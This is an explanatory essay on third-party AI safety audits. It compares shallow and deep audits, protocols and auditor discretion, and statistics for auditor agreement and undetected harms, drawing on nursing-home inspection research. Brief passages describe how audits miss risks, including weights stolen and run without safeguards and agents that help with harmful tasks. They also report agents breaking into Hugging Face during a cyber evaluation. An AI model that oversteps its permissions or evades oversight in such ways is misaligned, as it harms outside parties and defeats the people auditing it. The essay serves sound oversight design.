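# Reliability versus thoroughness in third-party AI safety audits

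## What is a third-party AI safety audit, and how is its quality measured?

In a third-party AI safety audit, an organization outside an AI developer checks the developer's systems or practices against stated claims or standards. The claim might be that a chatbot will not help anyone make a nerve agent, or that the company tests every model before its own engineers start using it. The auditor might be a nonprofit, a government institute, or a security or accounting firm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of the developer Anthropic's published risk reports. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release.

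The word "audit" has no settled meaning in the field. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that drew on her team's survey of hundreds of assessment efforts, Miranda Bogen (2025) complained that people use "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She worried that when terms are this vague, a box-ticking exercise can pass for scrutiny.

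*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation, assessment and audit. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or organisation. Assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For audits of the most advanced developers, the paper also requires deep and secure access to non-public information. Many outside checks lack this access but still count as audits in the broader sense.

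People who rely on an audit want its result not to depend on which auditor did the work, and they want the auditor to find whatever is wrong. A short check against shared written instructions seems like a good way to get auditors to agree, while a long investigation in which the auditor chooses what to examine seems like a good way to find hidden harm. Whether the two aims conflict is an empirical question, and researchers can't answer it until they have defined how to measure agreement, detection and audit length.

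### What an auditor examines

A single evaluation shows how one model behaves under one set of conditions. For example, a tester might give a model 200 hacking tasks and find that it completes 60. An auditor uses such results as evidence for a broader judgment, usually about whether the developer's risk controls work as the developer claims.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures. The post also quotes a caveat that ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, still had to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

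Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's models, computing hardware and governance. The review of models extends to the software around them, including input and output filters and the security of user accounts. The hardware review covers how much the company has, how well it is guarded and what runs on it. The governance review covers who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, has a similar scope and adds significant incidents of real-world harm.

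The reason for casting the net so wide is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, where the auditor is right about the part and wrong about the whole. They describe four ways to commit one:

- The auditor clears the flagship product while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined.
- The model stays the same after the test, but the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
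- A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat helps with them once engineers build it into an agent that chains many steps together.
- The public interface has strong security and the servers that hold the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) do not, so a thief can take the weights and run them without any of the safeguards.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught trouble that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it tests models for deceptive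 behaviour and has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator (one that works inside the developer), but its point about timing holds regardless.

Broader audits are harder to judge consistently. Auditors can check results on a set of hacking tasks against an answer key, but there is no answer key for a safety culture, and two competent people can interview the same staff and come away with different views of it.

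### Depth and protocol

An audit's depth is separate from how closely it follows a protocol, though discussions of auditing tend to conflate the two. *Depth*, or thoroughness, is how much time, access and follow-up go into the audit. A *protocol* is a set of written instructions, shared by all auditors, on what to check, how to check it and how to score it. The less the protocol fixes, the more *discretion* the auditor has to choose what to examine and which leads to follow. Depth and discretion are easy to confuse because the familiar quick audit is a checklist and the familiar long one is an open investigation, but an auditor can also improvise a short audit or follow detailed instructions throughout a long one.

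Existing classifications do not quite separate the two. Bogen arranges assessments along a spectrum from exploratory (no boundaries set in advance) through structured and focused to specific (a single metric, or a claim that is either true or false). She also classifies them by independence, as does the report behind her talk, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025). In the report, independence depends on who controls which systems the inquiry includes, what questions the assessors may ask and which findings become public. This scheme is useful for deciding how far to believe an assessor, but it does not account for effort. Replacing independence with depth gives four combinations.

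| | Protocol fixes most of the work | Auditor has wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | Bias audit of a hiring tool under New York City's Local Law 144 | Outside red team with a few weeks of access |
| **Deep** | NIST's ARIA pilot, an imperfect fit | METR staff working inside Anthropic |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, and every auditor computes a specified measure of bias. Bogen thinks this standardised approach works very well for comparing organisations but poorly for spotting new forms of discrimination. She also notes that people have long argued over whether the chosen metrics are very informative.

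A red team is a group that attacks a system to discover how it fails. In the exploratory version that Bogen describes, a varied group of people tests the system however they like to see what they find. Developers run much of this work internally. When outsiders do it over a few weeks, through the same kind of interface that customers use, the audit is shallow and discretionary.

Audits that are both deep and bound by a protocol are the hardest kind to find in AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by NIST, the US standards institute, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Every application belonged to the same set of three scenarios, with names such as "Meal Planner" and "TV Spoilers", and the design included three levels of testing, with both model tests and red teaming. This is much more thorough than a single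 benchmark, but the pilot examined applications rather than the inner workings of a company. Financial auditing is a better match, since auditors read highly sensitive records and work to professional standards. Even there, Brundage and colleagues note, professional judgement is still indispensable, and attention to procedure can lead auditors to miss systemic problems.

METR's work with Anthropic is a current example of an audit with deep access and wide discretion. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged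 material or model architecture. With access this broad, METR presumably has considerable choice about where to look. The arrangement dates only from October 2026, so it shows how such an audit can be designed but has no record of results yet.

We also need numbers to define "shallow" and "deep" audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in an audit's conclusions. They offer their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

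| Level | Time | Typical access | Estimated cost | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a limited set of internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
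| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

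In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was achievable, AAL-2 was months away, AAL-3 was very difficult at best, and AAL-4 was infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

The levels are a useful measure of depth, but they also reflect discretion. Between AAL-1 and AAL-3, the auditor gains time, access and the authority to pursue any area of concern. If an AAL-3 audit of some company found five times as many problems as an AAL-1 audit, nobody could tell from that comparison whether the extra years or the added discretion was responsible. Brundage and colleagues recommend both a protocol and discretion. Auditors would follow a standard sequence of steps from scoping to reporting, but could choose metrics and widen the inquiry when something unexpected appeared. This recommendation leaves open how much two auditors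 following it would differ.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Auditors also differ in the kind of work they do. In a forum post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A tester generates a fact by measuring whether a model can write working exploit code, for example, while a reviewer analyses evidence by reading the developer's risk report and judging whether its conclusion follows from the facts in it. Shlegeris finds it odd that people conflate the two so often, and he cites *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. He thinks they require very different skills, and he sees little benefit in having the people who try to break into a company's network work for the same organisation that writes the overall verdict.

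METR's reviews of Anthropic show what evidence analysis involves. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also had measurements of Claude models that it had collected earlier for other purposes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on evidence that included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, so AAL-1 can describe both a reading of documents and a three-week battery of tests.

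Shlegeris expects that, in the period when AI is most dangerous, developers will report most of the relevant facts and third parties will generate only a small share. If so, a reviewer's verdict can be no more reliable than the company's disclosures. The AAL-2 design partly addresses this by having auditors rerun a sample of the developer's internal evaluations to check the reported results.

His other distinctions matter too for anyone who wants to compare auditors:

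- **Private or public grounds.** Some auditors turn confidential evidence into a conclusion that outsiders must take on trust. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering" and means no insult by it. Others use only what the reader can also see.
- **Treatment of silence.** An auditor can mark a developer down for withholding information or can make a best guess. The ratings site AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor score on security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible as a result.
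- **Present risk or preparedness.** Auditors can judge whether a company handles today's dangers or whether it is on course to handle later ones, and the later ones depend on contentious forecasts.
- **Comparability.** Some assessors set out to rank developers side by side. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* deliberately makes that very hard.

His table of real projects also records whether the assessor produces an analysis or reviews someone else's. Several of these choices can lead auditors to disagree even when neither has made an error. For example, if two auditors receive the same incomplete file, and one assumes the worst about the missing information while the other guesses, their scores will differ.

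### Agreement, truth and three ways to count

*Reliability* is the extent to which different auditors of the same subject reach the same findings. *Validity* is the extent to which the findings match the subject's true state. The *detection rate*, one part of validity, is the share of existing harms or violations that an audit finds.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. If a model has already seen a test set during training, two auditors who use that test set will agree closely on a misleading score. Two auditors can also report only real faults and still barely agree, because they report different ones. Brundage and colleagues ask for records good enough that another auditor could reproduce the approach and verify the results. That is valuable but weaker than reliability in the sense used here, because retracing the first auditor's steps does not show that the second would have chosen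 them independently.

Two publications give reasons to expect reliability problems in AI safety audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed in a 2025 report that assessors often structure their research designs differently and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a scheme for marking developers' written safety policies, warns that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and might lead to inconsistent scores. Neither publication measured agreement between auditors, which requires at least two of them to examine the same subject separately. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to take in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ, which would help with measuring agreement.

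Even with such data, the result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Suppose two auditors, A and B, score the same 100 items as pass or fail. Each marks 10 items as fail, and 3 of those items are the same for both.

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **A passes** | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*. The auditors give the same score to 3 + 83 = 86 items, or 86%.

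Most of that comes cheaply, however. Two people who each failed 10 items at random would both fail an item 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by luck. *Kappa* subtracts the luck. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.22 is poor.

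*Overlap* is the number of problems that both auditors found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. It excludes items that both auditors passed. Here, both auditors found 3 problems and each found 7 that the other missed, so the overlap is 3 out of 17, or about 18%.

From the same results, a developer can truthfully report 86% agreement and a critic 18% overlap. The figures differ so much because failures are rare. If each auditor had failed 50 items and they had still disagreed on 14, agreement would again be 86%, but kappa would be 0.72 and overlap about 75%. Overlap is probably the most useful of the three measures for somebody who has to act on the failures. In the original case, B passed seven of the ten items that A failed, so most of what the company must repair depends on which auditor it gets.

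Kappa also needs a fixed list of items, because its calculation includes the 83 items that both auditors passed. An auditor with the discretion to follow leads deep into a company's files has no such list, and nobody can count the things that two investigators both examined and found acceptable without recording them. Overlap can still be calculated for such an audit. But a kappa from a checklist inspection is not directly comparable to an overlap from an open investigation, so a kappa of 0.22 and an overlap of 18% do not show which kind of audit is more consistent.

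None of the three measures gives the detection rate. If all 17 suspected faults are real and there are no others, each auditor found 10 of 17, or 59%. If only the 3 joint findings are real, each auditor found everything and raised seven false alarms. There may also be faults that neither auditor found. A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives a rough estimate of the total. If every reported fault is real and the auditors searched independently, there are 10 × 10 / 3, or about 33 faults, and each auditor found about 30% of them. Auditors with similar training probably notice the same easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes 33 too low.

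## Why might agreement and depth conflict?

Agreement and depth may conflict because both depend on how auditors choose what to check. Two auditors who follow the same protocol check the same items, so they report mostly the same problems and both miss whatever the protocol leaves out. If each auditor instead chooses where to look, they look in different places and probably find more between them, but their reports differ, and a reader who sees both may not know which to believe.

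Some of this survives a little arithmetic and some of it doesn't.

### Two auditors and fifty harms

Suppose a developer's systems contain 50 harms. An auditor finds each of them with probability p, independently of the other harms and of what a second auditor finds. One auditor then finds a share p of the harms on average. A harm escapes both auditors with probability (1 − p)², so the two of them together find 1 − (1 − p)². Both find the same harm with probability p². It follows that:

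overlap = p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

| Each auditor finds (p) | Two together find | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 11% |
| 40% | 64% | 25% |
| 80% | 96% | 67% |

*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to structured work with AI tools, uses the standard formula for joint detection to calculate that two independent review tools that each catch 55% of defects would together catch 79.8%.

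At p = 0.4, two honest and competent auditors share only a quarter of their combined findings, so a low overlap doesn't show that either was careless. In this model, p rises as auditors become more thorough, which improves both detection and agreement.

Agreement and depth conflict when time is short. Suppose each auditor can search only half of the company, and finds 80% of the harms in whatever she searches. A protocol could send both auditors to the same half, or each could pick a half at random. In the last row, for comparison, both auditors have enough time to search everything.

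| | Each finds | Both find | Together they find | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol sends both to the same half | 20 | 16 | 24 | 67% |
| Each picks her own half | 20 | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| Both search everything | 40 | 32 | 48 | 67% |

An auditor who searches half the company finds 20 harms whether or not she follows the protocol. The protocol reduces only what a second auditor adds, from 12 new harms when she chooses where to look to 4. So a regulator who can afford only one auditor loses no findings by imposing a protocol, at least on these assumptions. Discretion over where to look lowers agreement only when coverage is partial, because auditors who search everything have nothing to choose.

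Real auditors don't choose at random. Suppose 35 of the 50 harms sit in one half of the company and both auditors have the experience to guess which half. Each then finds 28, together they find about 34, and their overlap is 67%. Both the total and the overlap are higher than when the auditors pick at random. A protocol would do just as well if its author knew where the harms were, so the argument for discretion depends on the on-site auditor knowing something the protocol's author did not. The harms also stay in place in this model, whereas a developer who has read the protocol might move them.

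### A test on usability evaluators

Independence is a strong assumption, and usability research offers a way to check it. In a usability test, people try out a product while evaluators watch for problems. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Together they reported 93 different problems. All four evaluators reported 20% of these, while 46% were each reported by only one. According to Userfocus' *If I mentioned the ‘observer effect’ in usability testing*, each evaluator found about half of the 93.

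Under the model, a p of about 0.46 would produce that average. About 5% of the problems would then have been reported by all four evaluators, and 32% by only one. The real figures are both higher, probably because some problems were obvious to everybody and others took luck or a particular skill to find.

The evaluators also agreed more on severe problems. Of these, 41% were found by all four evaluators and only 22% by just one. This is encouraging if severe problems are generally easier to see, but it may not carry over to AI audits, where someone may have deliberately hidden the worst problem.

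The evaluators in this experiment had no choice about what to watch, and they still disagreed. Sharing evidence does not guarantee agreement, because people notice different things in it and set different thresholds for calling something a problem. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found the same kind of disagreement across three common methods, among both novice and experienced evaluators.

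Agreement falls further when evaluators also choose their own tasks, users or methods. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts average agreement at about 17% when little is the same between evaluators. In the model, that would mean each evaluator finds about 29% of the problems. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports agreement ranging from 5% to 65% across methods. Some of the spread probably comes from how problems are counted, because two differently worded reports of one problem count as two unless somebody matches them, and people disagree about what matches.

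### Shared error and individual error

The model so far counts harms, but many audits end in an overall judgment. The error in those judgments can be split, using a standard result in statistics, into error that all auditors share and error that differs between them.

Suppose auditors rate a developer's risk from 0 to 100, and the correct rating, which nobody knows, is 70. *Bias* is the gap between the auditors' average rating and 70. *Variance* measures how widely their ratings scatter around that average. For an auditor picked at random:

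expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct rating is 70 and a protocol leads every auditor to a rating of 50. The variance is zero, the bias is −20, and the expected squared error is 400. Without the protocol, ratings average 65 with a standard deviation of 25, so the expected squared error is 5² + 25² = 650. The protocol does better here, even though it is wrong by 20 points every time. If the standard deviation were 15 instead, the error without the protocol would be 5² + 15² = 250, and auditors would do better using their own discretion.

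Averaging two independent ratings halves the variance, so adding a second auditor in the wide-scatter case reduces the error from 650 to about 338, which is below the protocol's 400. Averaging two protocol ratings still gives 50, so the protocol's error stays at 400. Extra auditors can reduce variance, but they can't reduce a bias that they share.

A protocol can leave bias in place by omitting something that matters, and it can also add bias. If the instructions tell every auditor to score an undocumented safeguard as missing, every rating of a careful but secretive company will be too harsh by about the same amount. A protocol can also reduce bias by forcing auditors to do a tedious check they would all otherwise skip. Agreement between auditors doesn't show which of these effects a particular protocol has, because agreement only measures variance.

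### Older versions of the problem

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI audits existed. The entry on the *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma* in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences traces one version of it to Cronbach and Gleser, who in 1957 suggested a trade-off between how much a test covers (its bandwidth) and how precisely it measures any one thing (its fidelity). Broad tests predict broad outcomes, such as overall job performance, moderately well, but the best predictions come from matching a specific test to a specific outcome.

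For audits, this suggests deciding first what the reader wants to know. A narrow protocol is well suited to testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, but poorly suited to judging whether the company is safe. Personnel managers tend to assume that narrow measures are better, according to *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*. Slides from the Personality Project recommend broad measures for predicting real outcomes, comparing them to fishing nets, which catch more fish than spears.

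Psychometricians discovered in the 1940s and 1950s that making a test more reliable can make it less valid, a result known as the *attenuation paradox* (Engelhard, 1993, *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*). In Tucker's 1946 illustration, every item on a test is equally difficult and perfectly reliable. Anyone who passes one item therefore passes them all. The only possible scores are zero and full marks, so the test can't distinguish a good candidate from an excellent one. A safety protocol with 100 items that all probe the same refusal behaviour would have a similar defect, because the items would effectively repeat a single question.

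How often this happens in practice is another matter. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the paradox shrinks, though it does not vanish, with a better measure of validity, and that people had a greatly magnified idea of how common it was in real testing. Tucker himself thought it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low, as Engelhard notes in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*. The reliability at issue is also consistency between test items rather than between auditors, so the paradox is a warning about redundant checklists more than about agreement. (Psychology's "reliability paradox", in which a task that affects everyone alike is bad at ranking them, is a separate problem.)

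Generalizability theory fits auditing most closely because it separates measurement error by source. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with a hypothetical writing test, in which each person writes essays on several prompts and several raters mark them. In an audit, the developers correspond to the writers, the auditors to the raters, and the items they check to the prompts.

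In the example, real differences between writers have a variance of 0.25. Three sources of error can change the writers' ranking. Some people do better on some prompts (0.15), raters rank people differently (0.04), and there is leftover noise (0.12). These figures are for one prompt and one rater, and averaging shrinks them. With three prompts and two raters:

error = 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

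reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

Now suppose that every future version of the test will use the same three prompts. The 0.05 that came from the prompts no longer counts as error, since the prompts never vary. It becomes part of what the test measures:

reliability = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88

The writers, the essays and the raters are the same as before. The figure rose because the question narrowed to how well these people write on these three prompts. Brennan warns that an investigator who fixes the prompts cannot draw inferences about different ones. Similarly, a shared protocol can raise a reliability figure without anyone learning more about the developer.

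Brennan's numbers are also relevant to how to spend an audit budget. Doubling the prompts from three to six raises the original 0.74 to 0.82, while doubling the raters instead, from two to four, raises it only to 0.78. If audits had a similar pattern of error, widening what they check would be better than sending more people to check the same things. Brennan made up the figures for teaching, so readers shouldn't put much weight on the values themselves.

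AI researchers have started to apply the theory to model testing. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking language models which brands they recommend, uses it to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats the choice of model and the choice of prompt as sources of measurement error. Applying the theory to third-party audits would mean treating the auditor as another source of error, which would require several auditors to examine the same developers.

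### Estimating what both auditors missed

Disagreement between auditors has a use. In the earlier example with 50 harms, two auditors who pick their own halves find 20 each and have 8 in common. Someone who knows only those three numbers can work backwards to the total with the fish-counting method from the previous section, which ecologists call *capture-recapture*. The second auditor found 8 of the first auditor's 20 harms, or 40%. If she finds 40% of harms in general, her own 20 must be 40% of the total:

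estimated total = 20 × 20 / 8 = 50

The two auditors together found 32 harms, so about 18 remain undetected. Software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

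When the counts are small, a few more or fewer shared findings change the estimate a lot. If the auditors had shared 6 findings instead of 8, the estimate would be 67, and with 10 it would be 40. With no shared findings, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's variant avoids this by adding one to each count before dividing and subtracting one at the end. It gives 48 in this example.

A shared protocol is a more serious problem for this method than small samples, because the estimate leaves out any harms in areas that neither auditor searches. Suppose a company has 50 harms, 25 in each half, and both auditors search the same half. If each finds 20 and they share 16, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, which covers only the half they searched. Having found 24 between them, they would conclude that one harm is left, when in fact there are 26. The same thing can happen without a written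 protocol if the auditors rely on the same tools.

A similar error occurs when some harms are easier to find than others. El Emam and Laitenberger measured its size by simulating 1,000 inspections under each of 48 sets of conditions. In one group of simulations, a document had 30 defects, and two equally able inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

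| Hard defects among the 30 | Median error of Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | −27% |
| 20 | −53% |

With 20 hard defects, the inspectors find about 12 defects, and the typical estimate of the total is 14. They would think they had almost finished when 18 defects remained in the document. Their search looks thorough because the easy defects appear on both lists, but both inspectors miss most of the hard ones. The usability evaluators' results suggest that such differences in difficulty are common.

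Differences between the inspectors cause much less error. When all the defects were easy and one inspector had an 81% chance of finding each while the other had 9%, the median error was only −10%. A regulator using the method can therefore tolerate one weak auditor more easily than two strong auditors who tend to miss the same problems.

More inspectors improve estimates of the total number of defects, but only to a limited extent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends using the jackknife estimator with a model that lets some defects be harder to find than others. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulation with two inspectors and 20 hard defects, the jackknife estimate was 53% too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Few AI developers are likely to commission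 four separate deep audits.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. Suppose 5 of each auditor's 20 findings are mistakes, and none of the mistakes coincide. Each auditor then has 15 real findings, 8 of which they share, and removing the mistakes lowers the estimate from 50 to 28. Auditors would therefore need to verify their findings before the estimate is calculated. They would also need to examine the developer at about the same time, since a harm that the developer fixes after the first audit looks like one that the second auditor missed.

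Of these assumptions, independence and equal difficulty matter most, because violating either usually makes the estimate too low, so the developer looks safer than it is. An estimate that is too low can still lead to the right decision. In an example from El Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects, and the method estimates a total of 24. The inspection appears to have caught 83% of the defects when it caught 67%, but both figures are above a 57% threshold, so the decision is the same. They found that Chapman's version was better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. For an AI audit with verified findings, an estimate far above the number found is a good reason to keep looking, while an estimate close to that number is only weak evidence that little remains.

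## Does a shared protocol make inspectors agree?

The calculations in the previous section assume that auditors who share a protocol carry out all of it. Studies of working inspectors can test that assumption, but few exist. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, knew of almost no data on whether regulatory inspectors agree, in any industry, apart from nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. They thought agencies were afraid of the answer, since a defence lawyer could use evidence in court that inspectors' judgments were arbitrary. Sending two sets of inspectors into one building is also expensive, and a nuisance to the people who work there.

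The comparison of the two countries found that inspectors with a few vague standards agreed with each other much more than inspectors with hundreds of precise rules, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, after negotiating them with the industry, unions and consumer groups. The standards included respect by staff for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed them as motherhood statements, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite agreed at the time. Inspectors had a 20-page guide to the key issues under each standard, but no detailed instructions for collecting evidence or turning it into a score.

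To measure reliability, the researchers sampled 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, one of which refused to take part. An experienced nurse, working alone, inspected each home while the government's team of two or three inspectors was there. The team's visit averaged 6.5 hours, and the nurse usually stayed longer. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

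Each home's total score is the sum of its 31 ratings. The reliability coefficient for these totals, on which 1 would be perfect, was 0.93 before the two sides compared notes and 0.96 afterwards. The two sides also agreed well on single standards. They gave the same rating in 88% of homes for "homelike environment", which nobody had expected inspectors to rate consistently. Easy passes do not explain this agreement. The nurses were told to favour homes with problems, and the homes they chose met only 18 of the 31 standards on average. The two sides also agreed on failures as often as on passes.

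American inspectors had far more rules, larger teams and more hours in the building. Three sets of double inspections there gave much lower figures.

| Place | Homes | Time between visits | Who inspected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | 30.5 days on average | A state team, then a federal team | Both cited 8% of 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Two teams from the same state department | The second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
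| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | A state team and an independent team | Both cited 58% of deficiencies |

The Tennessee figure leaves out what only the second team found, so it is not an overlap in the sense used earlier. The second team cited about twice as many deficiencies as the first. If the first team cited 100 rules and the second cited 200, with 25 in common, the two teams cited 275 different rules and the overlap is about 9%. Tennessee's inspectors therefore agreed about as little as Wisconsin's, even though both Tennessee teams worked for the same department and visited a day apart.

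### Why more rules could mean less agreement

Between 1988 and 1993, the research team watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. Braithwaite and Braithwaite's explanation, drawn from these visits, starts with the large number of American rules. When a nursing home complained that a rule was vague, or a consumer group complained that nobody could enforce it, lawmakers tended to split it into narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. Reforms that year cut them to 357, but a 1987 law added many more, and most states also had their own. Most inspectors were nominally checking over a thousand rules.

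Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind during a visit. Inspectors forgot some and relied on a familiar few. "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly," one said of her state's rules. The familiar rules varied with local history and with who was on the team, since nurses tended to cite nursing problems and pharmacists pharmacy problems. Two teams with the same rulebook could therefore check different parts of it.

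Inspectors also rated the parts they had not checked. A team usually started with a problem it had noticed and then looked for a rule number to assign to it. Once every problem had a number, the team leader ticked "met" for all the remaining rules without reading them. In one home, the team passed every dietary rule because the dietary problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of the same rules.

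Two teams could disagree even about a problem both had seen. Restraining a resident improperly might break separate rules on restraint, doctors' orders, resident choice and freedom of movement. Whether a team cited one of these or all of them depended on how long it searched the rulebook and how severely it wanted to treat the home. Lawmakers had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but this gave inspectors more rules to choose from. Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a paradox of discretion. They also describe a related reliability paradox, in which trying to make each part of the law precise makes the whole less reliable.

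After the visit, the Australian teams went through all 31 standards together and listed the good and bad evidence on each. If they had no evidence on a standard, they had to get some, because they would soon have to explain the rating to the home's managers.

Detailed protocols for checking a single rule caused similar problems. American inspectors had a long list of questions for residents, and often the time ran out or the resident tired before the end. Inspectors got proper answers to the early questions and fudged or skipped the later ones. Until October 1990 they also had to choose residents at random. Some quietly added a resident who had complained of mistreatment, while others did not pursue such a case because it was not in the sample. On one visit four nurses spent 37 minutes arguing over whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for sampling purposes.

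A New York evaluation shows that some of the resulting disagreement reflected well on the inspectors. Its protocol told them to judge from a patient's chart whether a pressure ulcer was improving. One inspector went and watched the patient's treatment, and found that the care was inadequate and the ulcer was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the disagreement to this inspector doing more than the instructions required. They described that kind of deviation as extremely prevalent, and their remedy was more structure.

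### Problems with the comparison

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their claim about the two countries may simply be wrong, because all the samples were small and all the designs had flaws. The numbers also make the gap look wider than it was. The Australian 0.93 is for total scores, in which errors on different standards partly cancel out. If the 31 standards all reflect one underlying quality and the errors are independent, a correlation of r between the two sides on each standard produces this reliability for the total:

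31r / (1 + 30r)

With r = 0.30, the result is 0.93. Quite weak agreement on each standard could thus have produced the headline figure.

The percentages for single standards show that agreement was better than that, and they can be roughly converted to overlap. Homes in the sample failed an average of 13 of 31 standards, or 42%. If each side failed 42% of homes on a particular standard and they agreed on 88% of homes, both would fail 36% of homes and each would fail another 6% alone. The overlap would be 36/48, or 75%, which is only moderately better than the 58% in New York and Massachusetts but far above the figures for Wisconsin and Tennessee.

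Timing may explain part of the difference among the American studies, since the teams that visited together agreed most. In Wisconsin, however, the second team visited a month after the first and found more problems, so repairs between visits do not explain the disagreement. An internal government memorandum concluded that most of the problems found in the second inspection had existed during the first.

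The federal inspectors were probably stricter, or searched harder. In the more serious of the two categories with any citations, the state teams cited three breaches and the federal teams cited 28, so the overlap could be at most 11%. A difference in strictness limits the overlap however good the rulebook is. Strictness also differed between the teams in New York and Massachusetts. When both teams returned four months later to check the deficiencies they had agreed on, the state teams judged that homes had corrected 96% of them, and the independent teams 71%.

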